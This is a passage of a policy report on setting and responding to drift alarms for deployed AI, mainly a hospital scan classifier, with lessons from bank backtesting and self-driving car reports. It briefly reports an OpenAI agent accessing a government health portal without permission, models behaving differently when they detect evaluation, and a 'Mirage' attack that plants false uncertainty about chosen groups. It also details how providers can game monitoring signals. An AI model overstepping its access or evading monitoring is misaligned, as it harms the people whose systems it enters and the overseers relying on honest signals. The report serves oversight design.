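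They also assume that cases within each period are independent and come from one stable source. Suppose a site with no real problem alternates between easy weeks at 3% error and hard weeks at 7%, perhaps because a specialist clinic runs every other week. Its average error rate is 5%, but its chance of reaching ten errors is 0.1% in an easy week and 16% in a hard one. The false-alarm rate averages 8%, almost three times the stated 2.8%. Dolin and colleagues list dependence over time as future work. Until that work is done, a provider could measure how much the error rate varies between ordinary weeks and use that variation to set the threshold.

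Dolin and colleagues present the shortage of labels as a problem that is still open, and they leave out generative models. The proposal is therefore ready to become a standard for systems like the hospital classifier, which has weekly expert checks, but not yet for a system that writes clinical notes.

### Many sites and many subgroups

If the regulator tested five patient groups separately at each of the 40 sites, it would run 200 tests a week. With a 2.8% chance of a false alarm per test, that would produce 5.6 false alarms a week on average. The plan described earlier, which tests each site as a whole and each group across the network, takes 45 tests a week and produces 1.3 false alarms on average.

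The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. For audits, it may be enough for the regulator to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues point to two methods for this, e-BH and SAFFRON, which is for tests that arrive one after another.

The gambler's money shows how e-BH works. Each of the 40 sites has its own gambler, who started with £1. To keep the false discovery rate at 10%, the regulator ranks the sites by money and looks for the largest number $k$ such that the top $k$ sites each have at least

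$$\frac{40}{0.10\times k}$$

pounds. Those $k$ sites get an alarm. A single site needs £400, but if five sites are doing badly, £80 each is enough. Nine errors in a week multiply a gambler's money by 3.7. After four such weeks she has about £190, which is too little for one site alone but enough if two others have reached £134. After five weeks she has about £700 and needs no company.

If every site is sound, the method limits the chance of any false alarm to 10%. The guarantee also holds when the sites' results depend on one another. Limiting the share of false alarms suits audits better than suspensions, though, because a wrongly suspended hospital is no better off if the other nine alarms were right.

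### When many sites alarm together

Dependence between sites matters because one cause can affect all of them. The cause may be a real change, such as a software update from a scanner manufacturer, or a problem with the monitor. For example, if the classifier's true error rate was already 6% at approval, the network raises about three alarms a week even though nothing has changed.

Patient mix can have a similar effect. Surgical charts often adjust for it using each patient's predicted risk. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) examined more than 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery data and found that these charts gave more frequent false alarms as the average risk score fell. A threshold set on last year's patients may therefore have a different false-alarm rate this year at every hospital whose patients have changed in the same way.

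Alarms at several sites in the same week may have a common cause. If 40 sites are working properly and their errors are independent, five or more will reach the alarm threshold of ten errors in the same week only about once every three and a half years. Five alarms in one week should therefore prompt a single search for a common cause before anyone opens five separate audits.

A chart for the whole network helps too. Experts expect 200 errors in 4,000 checks, and chance variation usually keeps the number between about 173 and 227. If the error rate at every site rises from 5% to 6%, the expected number becomes 240, which stands out within a week even though few sites would raise an alarm on their own. The site charts are still needed because a single bad site barely changes the network average.

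### What frequent alarms do to the people who receive them

England's hospitals have had an alarm system of this kind since 2007. Imperial College London runs CUSUM charts on deaths in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at every acute hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals). It sends copies of its alerts to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator.

*Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) explains that the system's designers prioritized suppressing false alarms because too many would erode confidence in the tool. Each chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. Across 135 trusts and 122 groups, that still means about 17 false alarms a year, or 49 over the study's three years. The system produced 255 alerts in that time, so chance alone may explain up to 19% of them. At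 a 5% chance per chart, the expected number of false alarms would be more than 800 a year.

The researchers also review each alert by hand. They withhold it if the expected number of deaths is below five or if the trust received the same alert within the past nine months. In *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018) count 860 alerts up to October 2016, of which 654 went to trusts. The regulator pursued 154 of the 204 alerts whose files Cecil and colleagues examined. Trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of the pursued cases, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected patients' outcomes. A review of two dozen patient files might also find something to improve at a hospital without an alert, so the 69% is not the share of true alarms.

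Falling death rates after an alert are no better as proof. The average affected group had 3.8 deaths a month in the quarter that ended with the alert, against 2.0 expected, and 2.5 a month in the next quarter. But the letters took 13 to 22 weeks to go out, so much of the fall came before the trusts had read them. Some trusts may have noticed the problem themselves. Alarms also tend to follow unusually bad periods, and the next period tends to be better even if nobody acts. In the hospital example, a sound site that has just had ten errors will have five the next week, on average. A regulator that counts such improvements as successes will judge a trigger effective even if most of its alarms are false.

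It is harder to establish whether people come to ignore true alarms, and the English files offer only indirect evidence. Cecil and colleagues found that the regulator pursued 79% of first alerts but only 44% of those from a trust that had already had an alert for the same condition within 12 months. The regulator could have grown weary of repeat alerts, or it could reasonably have decided not to pursue them because an investigation was already under way. In 62% of all cases, the files did not record the reason for the regulator's decision.

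Trusts also reported deficiencies in care less often after repeated alerts (52% of cases) than after a single alert (75%). Either repeated alerts are more often false, perhaps because the risk adjustment works poorly for some hospitals, or trusts search less thoroughly the second time. A higher threshold for repeated alerts would address the first problem, but the second would need an outside reviewer.

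## Reporting an alarm and responding to it

Suppose experts at one of the 40 hospitals find ten errors among this week's 100 checked scans. The site has reached its alarm threshold, but most such alarms are false. The first steps should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse, and later steps should rest on stronger evidence than one week's results.

### The first report

The hospital's clinical lead and the company should hear of the alarm on the same day. The hospital can change who reads its scans, and the company knows whether it has altered the software and whether other sites have the same problem. The regulator needs only a short notice at this stage. With a cut-off of ten errors, the network would send about one notice a week even if nothing were wrong at any site, and a regulator can record and compare that many without investigating each one.

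The deadline should run from the day the count reached ten, because the record establishes that date. People can argue for weeks about when a company knew it had an "incident". A rule could allow two working days from the day of the tenth case for the notice and 15 days for the first findings, which leaves time to check 400 more scans.

Incident forms offer a partial model for the content. The European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, asks at first only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, proposes asking for more at the outset, such as whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor and whether people relied on it too much. The Commission's approach suits an alarm better, because on the first day nobody knows whether anything has gone wrong at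 all. For the hospital, the first notice might contain:

- the count, the sample size and the threshold (10 errors in 100 random checks, alarm at 10);
- the counts for the previous eight weeks at this site and across the network;
- the versions of the classifier and the scanner software, with any recent changes;
- the date of the alarm and the estimated date on which the decline began;
- the number of patients whose scans the classifier has read since then;
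- what the site has done so far, and who decides what happens next.

The fourth item will usually be a guess. A site at 8% takes 3.6 weeks on average to reach ten errors, so a real decline has probably lasted several weeks by the time of the alarm. As a simple remedy, Sidhu and colleagues mention having the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They also stress that investigators need records of how people used the system, what had changed since deployment and who had approved it. The hospital and the company should preserve those records from the first day, before anyone repairs anything.

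The fifth item concerns patients whose scans have already been misread, because correcting the classifier later won't help them. In 3.6 weeks the classifier reads about 3,600 scans at the site, and at an 8% error rate about 108 more patients than usual get a wrong result. Rereading all 3,600 scans would take 300 hours. If the further checks confirm the decline, the hospital could reread the scans marked "normal" first, since a missed tumour does more harm than an unnecessary test.

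### Five responses

| Response | What it means at one hospital | When it fits | Readers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Hospital and company look for a change in scanners, software or patients | Every alarm | None |
| More labelled cases | Experts check 400 new random scans | Every alarm, unless the count itself was a mistake | 33 hours, once |
| Outside audit | Independent experts examine the scans, the records and the explanation | Repeated alarms, alarms at several sites, or a dispute over the cause | Depends on the sample |
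| Restricted use | People read the scans that the classifier handles badly | A confirmed decline with a known, confined cause | 33 hours a week in the example below |
| Suspension | People read every scan | A confirmed decline with no known cause, or 15 errors in the first 100 checks | 83 hours a week |

An explanation should not be enough to close an alarm, because people can find a plausible one for almost any bad week. It should also predict something the hospital can check. Suppose the company blames a new type of scanner that produces 40% of the site's scans, and eight of the ten errors turn out to be on those scans. If the scanner made no difference, eight or more of ten errors would fall on its scans only about one time in 80. That is good evidence if the company named the scanner before looking at the errors, but much weaker evidence if it tried 20 possible causes and reported the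 one that fitted. The hospital can use the 400 new scans to test the explanation as well as the error rate.

Once the cause of an alarm is confirmed, use of the system can be restricted to the cases that the cause doesn't affect. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of locked models, that the classifier gets 14% of scans from the new machines wrong and 4% of the rest. If 400 of the 1,000 weekly scans come from new machines, it makes 80 errors a week. If radiologists with a 4% error rate take over those 400 scans, the total falls to 40. Suspending the classifier would also result in 40 errors, but would take two and a half times as much of the radiologists' time.

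Retraining the model is a poor automatic response to an alarm. At a workshop in March 2025, some participants warned that frequent updates may themselves make drift worse, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. They raised this as an argument against low thresholds, which would prompt more interventions. Others suggested a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention, as in the table. They added that the intervention threshold must lie below the point at which the harm can no longer be mitigated.

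### Automatic and discretionary consequences

If ten errors automatically suspended the classifier for a week, false alarms would suspend it for a total of 59 site-weeks a year at sites where it was working properly, and radiologists would have to spend about 4,900 additional hours reading scans. Letting officials decide whether to suspend it avoids this waste but takes time. If they spend four weeks deciding what to do about a site where the error rate really is 8%, the classifier makes 120 additional errors.

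A rule can combine automatic responses with an official's judgment. Steps that impose little burden and can be reversed, such as sending notices, preserving records and running the 400 additional checks, can happen without anyone's permission. More burdensome steps can take effect by default on a fixed date unless a named official decides otherwise and writes down why. For example, if the second sample confirms a decline, the restriction begins the following Monday. An official who knows that every hospital received the same faulty scanner update can set the restriction aside and deal with the update instead.

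Without the written reason, nobody can tell later whether discretion was used well. This was the problem in most of the English hospital mortality cases described earlier, where the regulator's files contained no reason for its decision.

An alarm from an agent that can send money or delete files should trigger an automatic halt before any discussion, because an hour's delay may allow harm that no one can undo.

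### What the FAMOS trial found

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, in which the regulator and developers test real products under controlled conditions to find where the rules do not fit them. Newton's Tree, one of the four companies that completed the pilot, makes a monitoring dashboard called FAMOS (Federated AI Monitoring Service). *Newton’s Tree’s Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS)*, the company's description in a UK government portfolio, presents the dashboard as a way for hospitals and vendors to "intervene in time".

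The FAMOS dashboard groups a system's inputs into clusters and highlights inputs that don't fit. It also tracks the system's outputs over time, which users can filter by medical condition to help tell a fault in the model from a change in public health. Finally, it records how often clinicians agree with the system. Very high or rising agreement may be a sign of automation bias, in which people accept the system's answer without examining the case. The MHRA's workshop report states that the dashboard cannot determine whether an error has occurred.

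The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a trial at Leeds Teaching Hospitals and NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde with chest X-ray systems from two companies, Qure.ai and Annalise. The study was retrospective, with a planned sample of nearly 3,000 patients, and the report includes only interim results.

The dashboard displayed data with little delay. X-rays from Glasgow had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, as those from Leeds. The Glasgow X-rays also fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A single baseline for Glasgow would therefore blend four different ones.

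The four human readers in Glasgow agreed with the AI more over time, while agreement among the four in Leeds stayed fairly stable. The Glasgow readers were all trainees and worked irregular hours, including nights. Three of the four in Leeds were radiographers with more than ten years' experience, and they read during the day. The report's summary states that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance" at one hospital, but the case study itself says only that the trend may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias, and that a single reader could be responsible for much of it.

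If a reader agrees with the AI on 90% of scans one month and 95% the next, the agreement rates alone can't show whether the reader has learned to see what the AI saw correctly or has given way when the AI was wrong. To check whether readers still catch the AI's mistakes, a hospital would need cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong.

Newton's Tree set out to test four hypotheses. The MHRA reports early support for two of them, that a dashboard can present trends reliably and that some trends indicate risk. The trial left open the two that concern the response to an alarm, which were that the trends have a place in a hospital's risk management and that the risks they reveal can be addressed. It also produced no method for setting thresholds, which the MHRA calls an unresolved challenge. The company recruited the readers for this trial of its own product. The MHRA warns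 that the sample may be too small to detect small effects and that the results may not apply elsewhere.

Workshop participants also found that FAMOS did not include demographic data, which hospitals often record incompletely. A decline confined to one group of patients could therefore go unnoticed.

### Who should act

The MHRA examined responsibilities in what it calls a simulation workshop, held on 4 March 2025. This was a structured discussion around the FAMOS dashboard, not a drill in which each party had to respond to a failure as it unfolded. Nobody recorded the session, and the MHRA treats the findings of its pilot workshops as exploratory. Readers can seldom tell from the published account which participant held which view, but it shows several disagreements.

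The law makes manufacturers ultimately responsible for monitoring after sale. Some delegates said that manufacturers may be unable to deal fully with risks that emerge only in a particular hospital, and wanted the hospital to manage those risks itself. Hospitals reported little contact with manufacturers after deployment, and each side complained that the other did not engage. Participants were interested in a standard for contracts under which manufacturers and hospitals would evaluate performance together on site.

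They also differed over what to report. Manufacturers may consider a fault reportable only when the system is consistently wrong, but the official advice to clinicians is to report any concern. Participants pointed out that Great Britain's new rules count erroneous results from diagnostic devices as incidents. Some feared that reporting every erroneous result would overwhelm the reporting system. According to the account, a high volume of reports does not excuse failing to meet a legal duty, and the MHRA can arrange tailored reporting for manufacturers with many reports.

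In the hospital example, experts check 4,000 scans in a normal week and confirm about 200 errors. Reporting each error individually would produce more than 10,000 reports a year about a system that is performing as approved. The regulator would learn more from a weekly count for each site, because it would also include the number of scans checked.

The group also asked whether every alarm should go to the MHRA. It considered leaving alerts about clinicians' agreement with the AI to hospital managers, and referring problems with the standard of care to the Care Quality Commission. Leaving an alert to local managers makes sense when the cause is one tired team on night shifts. But if agreement rises at 20 hospitals after the screen is redesigned, the cause is the product, and each hospital's manager may conclude that their staff need more training. The company should therefore receive the counts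 even when the hospital handles the alert.

The regulator, the MHRA, does not tell manufacturers how to monitor drift, only that their risk plans should cover the relevant risks. NHS England sets safety standards for makers and users of health software, and compliance is compulsory, but the law specifies no enforcement powers. The pilot report concludes that people might see a problem but fail to address it because it is unclear who has to respond.

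The MHRA's 2026 report on the second phase addresses its 31 recommendations to the MHRA, manufacturers, the bodies that assess devices and, in one case, all stakeholders. None is specifically for hospitals, although hospitals hold the scans and employ the people who read them.

A reasonable way to divide the work is to give each decision to whoever has the necessary data and the power to act on it. FAMOS already divides access in this way. A hospital can examine its own individual cases, a manufacturer sees anonymised trends for its products at every site, and an oversight body sees combined trends across products and sites. For the scan classifier, the duties might look like this:

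| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Check more scans | Hospital, automatically | It has the scans and the experts |
| Search for the cause | Company, with the hospital's records | It knows the software and can compare sites |
| Restrict or suspend at one site | Hospital, by the agreed rule | It can protect its own patients the same day |
| Restrict or suspend at all sites | Regulator, unless the company acts first | No single hospital can see or fix a common fault |
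| Set an alarm aside | Regulator | The company and the hospital both have a stake in the answer |
| Return to normal use | Hospital, after an independent check | The party that made the repair should not be the only one to judge it |

The contract between the company and each hospital should name the people who hold these roles and their deputies. Otherwise, an alarm raised on a Friday evening is likely to wait until Monday.

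### When stopping the system does harm

The choice of response also depends on what will replace the system. Suspension does harm if radiologists working alone make more mistakes than the classifier, but restricted use can still help. If the radiologists in the example above misread 9% of scans, suspension would raise weekly errors from 80 to 90, while restricting the classifier to the older machines would cut them to 60.

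Suspending the system can also delay results, a harm that a regulator would overlook if it counted only errors. Suppose a site has 40 spare hours of radiologists' time a week and each scan takes five minutes. The radiologists can read 480 of the 1,000 weekly scans, leaving 520 unread. After four weeks of suspension, 2,080 scans are waiting, and if scans are read in order, a patient scanned that day waits more than four weeks for a result.

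The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on monitoring and planned changes, held on 11 February 2026, where experts discussed such cases. One product they discussed was an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' records. Participants listed three fallbacks for a faulty system: an earlier version, a different AI system, or no AI at all. They doubted that working without AI would always be realistic, because hospitals come to depend on electronic systems and change their staffing and routines around them.

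Restoring an earlier version helps only if the update caused the decline. If the hospital has bought new scanners, the old version will receive the same unfamiliar scans. Restoring it also brings back any faults that the update fixed.

The workshop did not settle who must keep the service running. NHS safety standards place strong duties on the hospital, while medical device law has a different emphasis, and participants thought this difference could cause uncertainty in practice. They considered major outages part of the hospital's emergency planning, not the manufacturer's plan for changes. A suspension ordered by the regulator would not fit clearly into either.

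Participants also disagreed about how closely regulators should supervise repairs. Some wanted oversight of most changes, while others thought even significant ones could get lighter treatment. Participants wanted clarity on whether crossing an agreed threshold could start a planned update without a new application, but noted that change plans are not generally meant to deal with device failures. They agreed that small changes can add up. A company that answers six alarms with six minor adjustments may end up with a product that nobody has assessed as a whole. An audit after repeated alarms should therefore compare the current version with the approved one, not just with the previous one.

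Sometimes the component that triggered the alarm is also a safeguard. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that blocks unsafe text or sends urgent cases to a clinician. Rising disagreement with clinicians may be a reason to distrust the judge, but switching it off would let through the unsafe text it still catches. They recommend verifying the fallback before release. The hospital could have radiologists read every scan without the classifier on one planned day a year, to learn how many scans it can handle that way.

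The conditions for ending a suspension need to be stricter than those for starting one. If the site checked 400 scans and restarted with fewer than 29 errors, an unrepaired classifier with an 8% error rate would pass 26% of the time. During a suspension, the classifier can run silently while radiologists read every scan. If the site compares all 1,000 answers from a week and requires fewer than 64 errors, an unrepaired classifier passes only 2% of the time, and one whose error rate is back to 5% passes 97% of the time. Experts would have to settle the cases where the radiologist and classifier disagree, and check a random sample of the rest in case both are wrong.

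### Agents: two cases at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI paused an internal deployment after incidents and later restored it with added monitoring. Of the five responses, OpenAI used suspension first and closer monitoring second. That order suits agents, whose actions may be hard to reverse. A company can also pause its own internal use more easily than a regulator can stop a system that hospitals depend on. Outsiders can learn little from the decision to restore a system about whether the new monitoring is good enough. They would need to know which actions it detects, how quickly someone reviews an alarm, and which finding would lead to another pause.

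The second case involves a delay in notifying the government. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after it occurred, depending on the day in June.

Applying a 15-day deadline, like the one in several incident laws, gives very different results depending on when the clock starts:

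| Start of the clock | When the 15 days would have ended |
|---|---|
| The access in June | Between 16 June and 15 July |
| The discovery in August | Between 16 August and 15 September |

A notice on 10 September would have met the second deadline only if the discovery came on 26 August or later. It would have missed the first deadline by at least eight weeks.

Probably none of the AI incident laws described earlier would have triggered a reporting deadline. Access to a portal is not by itself one of the four kinds of incident in California's SB 53, and the European rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Data protection law may impose other duties, depending on what information the agent accessed.

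Of the signals for agents, an action outside the authorised scope is the most likely to have triggered a deadline in June. Uncertainty would have helped little, since an agent can be confident while entering a system it has no permission to use. If the operator had listed the destinations the agent might contact, without including the portal, software could have raised an alarm at the first request. If the agent had free access to the web, software would have treated the portal like any other site unless a separate rule flagged government services or pages that require a login.

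A trigger for such cases could add a reporting clock to the scope check described earlier. Blocked attempts go into a weekly count, but a completed access to someone else's system immediately raises an alarm and starts the clock, even if nobody has looked at the alarm yet. A person has one day to confirm that the access took place. The company then tells the owner of the affected system first, because only the owner can close the entry point and find out what the agent saw. Unlike the party at risk in the hospital example, which has experts and a weekly count of its own, the owner of a portal may not know that the agent exists.

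Automatic detection will not catch everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A credible report from an employee or an outsider should therefore trigger the same deadlines as an automated alarm. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support an investigation, so the operator needs a separate log of actions and permissions that goes back further than the longest plausible delay between an action and its investigation. A log kept for only 30 days would not have shown an investigator in August what an agent did in June.

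Deadlines should still run from the date of discovery in cases that no signal could have caught. But if every deadline runs from discovery, a company that reviews its logs twice a year can meet them as easily as one that reviews them every day.

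## How companies can game the signal

Suppose two companies sell scan classifiers, and both classifiers' error rates have risen to 8%. One company pays for 400 random checks a week at each site and will probably find the rise within a week or two. The other pays for only 20 and can't tell the rise from chance. If the regulator acts only on what companies report, it will audit the company that checks more, while the other keeps a clean record to show its customers. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure as a barrier to monitoring, along with administrative burden and the low priority organisations give to transparency.

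A company can lie about its error rate, for instance by reporting 5% when its records show 8%, but an inspector who compares the two can prove it. The company can instead change how the number is produced, by altering the model, the sample or the definition of an error. The report then matches the records, although patients get as many wrong answers as before. Bad faith is hard to prove in these cases because most such changes are reasonable in some circumstances.

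A model may distort the signal without the company intending it, by behaving differently when it detects monitoring. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were under evaluation.

### Ways to change the number

If the signal is confidence, the cheapest change is to the temperature, which rescales a classifier's probabilities. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 turns 70% confidence into 84%. A trigger that counts scans below 70% would then count only those that used to score below 60%, and the classifier would make exactly the same mistakes. A provider can get a similar effect by training the model to prefer confident answers to well-calibrated ones. (The reverse is also possible. In an attack called Mirage, a provider trains a model to show false doubt about chosen groups of people, which gives it an excuse to turn them away.)

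A company can game any signal by resetting its baseline. Suppose an alarm goes off when the error rate rises more than three points above the baseline, and the company releases an update every six months and measures a new baseline after each one. If the error rate climbs two points between updates, it can go from 5% to 11% in 18 months without an alarm. A new baseline is sometimes justified, however, for example after the experts who count the errors have corrected a mistake in their method.

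A company that can choose its reporting window can pick one with few errors. Suppose ten errors in a week trigger the alarm. A site with an 8% error rate has a 28% chance of reaching ten in a given week. If the company can report any one week of the month, it has to report ten or more errors only when all four weeks reach ten, and the chance of that is 0.6%.

A company can game the signal just as much through its choice of sample. Suppose it adds 500 routine follow-up scans, which the classifier almost never gets wrong, to a site's 1,000 ordinary ones. The same 80 errors are now out of 1,500 scans, so the error rate falls from 8% to 5.3%. Banks have done something similar when testing their risk models. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks compared their forecasts with results that included fees and commissions. This income is unrelated to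 the market losses the models forecast, and it can make a bad trading day look acceptable. They concluded that such data can lead supervisors to accept a faulty model and can significantly reduce the capital a bank must hold.

The company can also narrow the definition of an error. If doctors notice and correct 30 of a site's 80 errors before treatment starts, a company that counts only errors that "affected care" reports an error rate of 5% instead of 8%. The figure is true, but it depends on how alert the doctors are.

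Finally, an average can hide a high error rate in one group of patients, as it hid the 20% rate for patients with metal implants in the earlier example. Requiring separate figures for subgroups doesn't solve this if the company chooses the subgroups. A site with 100 implant patients a week could combine them with 500 other surgical patients whose error rate is 5%. The combined group would have 45 errors among 600 patients, or 7.5%, which is under the limit.

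### Abstaining on hard cases

Abstention can improve care and mislead a regulator at the same time. Suppose a classifier makes 80 errors a week at one site, an error rate of 8%. The company updates it to give no answer on the 200 scans a week where its confidence is lowest, which account for 45 of those errors. Radiologists now read these scans, spending five minutes on each, and misread 10% of them because they are hard.

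| In one week at one site | Classifier answers everything | Classifier abstains on 200 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the classifier answers | 1,000 | 800 |
| Its errors | 80 | 35 |
| Error rate that the company reports | 8% | 4.4% |
| Additional reading time for staff | None | 17 hours |
| Errors by staff on the 200 scans | None | 20 |
| Patients with a wrong result | 80 | 55 |

Patients are better off, but the company's figure exaggerates the improvement. The true error rate for the site's patients is 5.5%, and the reduction depends on additional reading by the hospitals. Across 40 sites, this takes 667 hours a week, the work of about 18 people.

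Now suppose the radiologists have no spare time, so they hurry and misread 20% of the difficult scans. The number of patients with a wrong result rises to 75, nearly as many as before the update, while the reported error rate stays at 4.4%. The weekly expert checks won't reveal this if experts choose their 100 scans only from those the classifier answered. The site's chance of an alarm in any week drops from 28% to about 1%.

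A regulator could require the company to report the share of scans on which the classifier abstains, and set a separate threshold for that share. Drawing the 100 checks from all 1,000 patients, whether the classifier or a radiologist read the scan, would also help. The resulting figure is the one that matters to patients, but it would include the radiologists' mistakes, so the company could fairly object to a penalty based on it alone.

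### What banks did under backtesting

The Basel rule judges banks by their own loss forecasts, so a bank can avoid exceptions (days with a larger loss than forecast) by forecasting larger losses. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) used daily forecasts and results extracted from the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks, and found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days. Accurate models would have produced about 74. The paper's estimates of how far each bank had overstated its risk ranged from 19% to 79%.

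This doesn't establish that the banks were gaming the rule. Overstating forecast losses raises a bank's capital requirement, which costs it money. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to a technical error, in which banks underestimated how far gains in one line of business offset losses in another. Whatever the cause, the count of exceptions was nearly useless as an alarm, because a model could have become much worse before it produced five exceptions in a year.

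An AI provider could get the same protection more cheaply. If it declares a 10% error rate for a classifier whose true rate is 5%, a tolerance of three points allows the true rate to reach 13%. The provider might lose some sales, but no rule would require it to set money aside because it declared a higher error rate. This is another reason for the regulator to set the baseline or a ceiling.

A regulator can also treat too few alarms as a warning. With a cut-off of ten errors, 40 sound sites should produce about 15 false alarms in 13 weeks. Fewer than five would occur by chance in only one in 900 such periods. Either the classifier has improved since approval, or somebody has changed the checks.

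Banks understate their risk when they most need to save capital, according to *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017). The paper uses 497 quarterly observations of large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. A bank with an accurate model should have had 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The actual average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

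Market turmoil explains part of that pattern, so Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another within the same quarter, and each bank with its own past. When a bank's equity capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. Understating risk lets such a bank hold less capital now, though it may face a penalty later.

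Their second test uses the boundary between the Basel rule's green and yellow zones, at five exceptions in a year. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues attribute this to burdens, such as closer scrutiny, that begin when a bank enters the yellow zone and don't grow with each further exception. A bank in the green zone has a strong reason to avoid these burdens, but a bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from understating its risk again.

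The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed a bank deciding to understate anything. Exceptions also cluster in time, so a bank that has just had five might have more because its model is still bad. Begley and colleagues argue that a model's quality is unlikely to change sharply at exactly five exceptions, and their finding about capital held up when they accounted for earlier exceptions. For the hospital trigger, the result suggests that the first alarm should not bring most of the consequences. If a site already under audit has nothing more to lose, the company has little reason to report the next alarm honestly.

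### JPMorgan's change of model

In January 2012, the US bank JPMorgan Chase replaced a risk model while one of its units, the Chief Investment Office, was over a limit based on that model. The unit held very large positions in credit derivatives. The case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* describes how its forecast loss exceeded the limit on four days in a row. On 30 January it switched to a new model, which appeared to halve the forecast immediately, although the positions had not become any safer. The bank later discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and went back to the old one. The trades eventually lost about 6.2 billion dollars.

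Excerpts from a US Senate subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) describe how the bank handled breaches of its own risk limits. Staff routinely reported the breaches to managers, but the bank neither reviewed them in depth nor acted immediately to lower the risk. It mostly ignored them or ended them by raising the limit. After its analysts concluded that the old risk model overstated risk, the bank hurriedly adopted a new one without the approval it should have obtained from its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

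The analysts may have believed what they said about the old model, and some models do overstate risk, as the Canadian banks' did. The timing makes the change so damaging. A lower forecast also leaves room for more risk under the limit. David Hendler, an analyst quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012), thought the change might have allowed or encouraged traders to take bigger positions.

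More reporting would not have been enough, because reports of the breaches had reached the bank's managers and the regulator had missed warnings of its own. The regulator's head, Thomas Curry, admitted there were "red flags we failed to notice and act upon", according to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013).

To guard against this manoeuvre, a trigger for AI could require the company to keep the old measure in force while an alarm is open and to run any new one alongside it. If the company behind the hospital classifier thinks its error estimate is too pessimistic, it can make that case after the audit, using both sets of figures.

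### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every "disengagement". *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined two main kinds, those where the car left autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected and those where safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Companies filed annual reports that gave the circumstances of each disengagement and the miles each car drove autonomously each month.

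The second kind depended on judgement. If a driver took over because a cyclist looked unsteady, nobody knew whether safety required it, and the company decided whether to count it. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) observed that different teams reported different things. According to MacDailyNews (2020), Chris Urmson, who led Waymo's self-driving programme before co-founding its competitor Aurora, wrote that the numbers meant little without a clear definition.

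The *Final Statement of Reasons* for the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 reform describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the rule was narrower. A company that followed the text would have reported fewer disengagements than one that followed the department's later description.

Test conditions differed as well. Suppose two companies use identical technology that averages one disengagement every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban streets and one every 1,000 miles in a city centre. The company that drives half its miles in the city reports one disengagement per 1,800 miles. The company that drives 5% of its miles there reports one per 6,900 and looks almost four times as good. Companies can therefore improve their figures by choosing easy roads, and their figures will get worse when they start testing in the rain,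 even though their cars are learning to handle more difficult conditions.

The rule also left out a good deal of testing because it covered only public roads in California and exempted driver-assistance systems. The Robot Report notes that Tesla, whose "Full Self-Driving" was exempt, was one of 34 licensed companies that reported no testing in one year.

People still ranked companies by their disengagement figures. Claims Journal (2020) reported that Waymo drove 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019 and that Cruise, General Motors' subsidiary, drove 12,221. Waymo (2019) had publicised its 2018 figure of 11,017 miles, with a chart of its falling disengagement rate, and wrote that the reports helped the state understand how well a car was doing its job. But Waymo has also said that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology, according to Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle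 Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*. VentureBeat (2020) reported that Cruise and Aurora also objected to the measure.

The companies had an interest in weaker reporting, but their objection is convincing because definitions and roads differed. The reporting also created a safety risk, because test drivers have a reason to wait a moment longer before taking the wheel if every takeover counts against their company. A public registry of AI error rates, like the one Grabowicz and colleagues propose, could put similar pressure on the experts who check scans.

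The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. It dropped disengagement reports because they had not given it meaningful insight into safety. The new data come from several sources, which leave the company different amounts of discretion:

| What the department receives | What counts | The company's discretion |
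|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably | Considerable, since the company decides why the driver took over |
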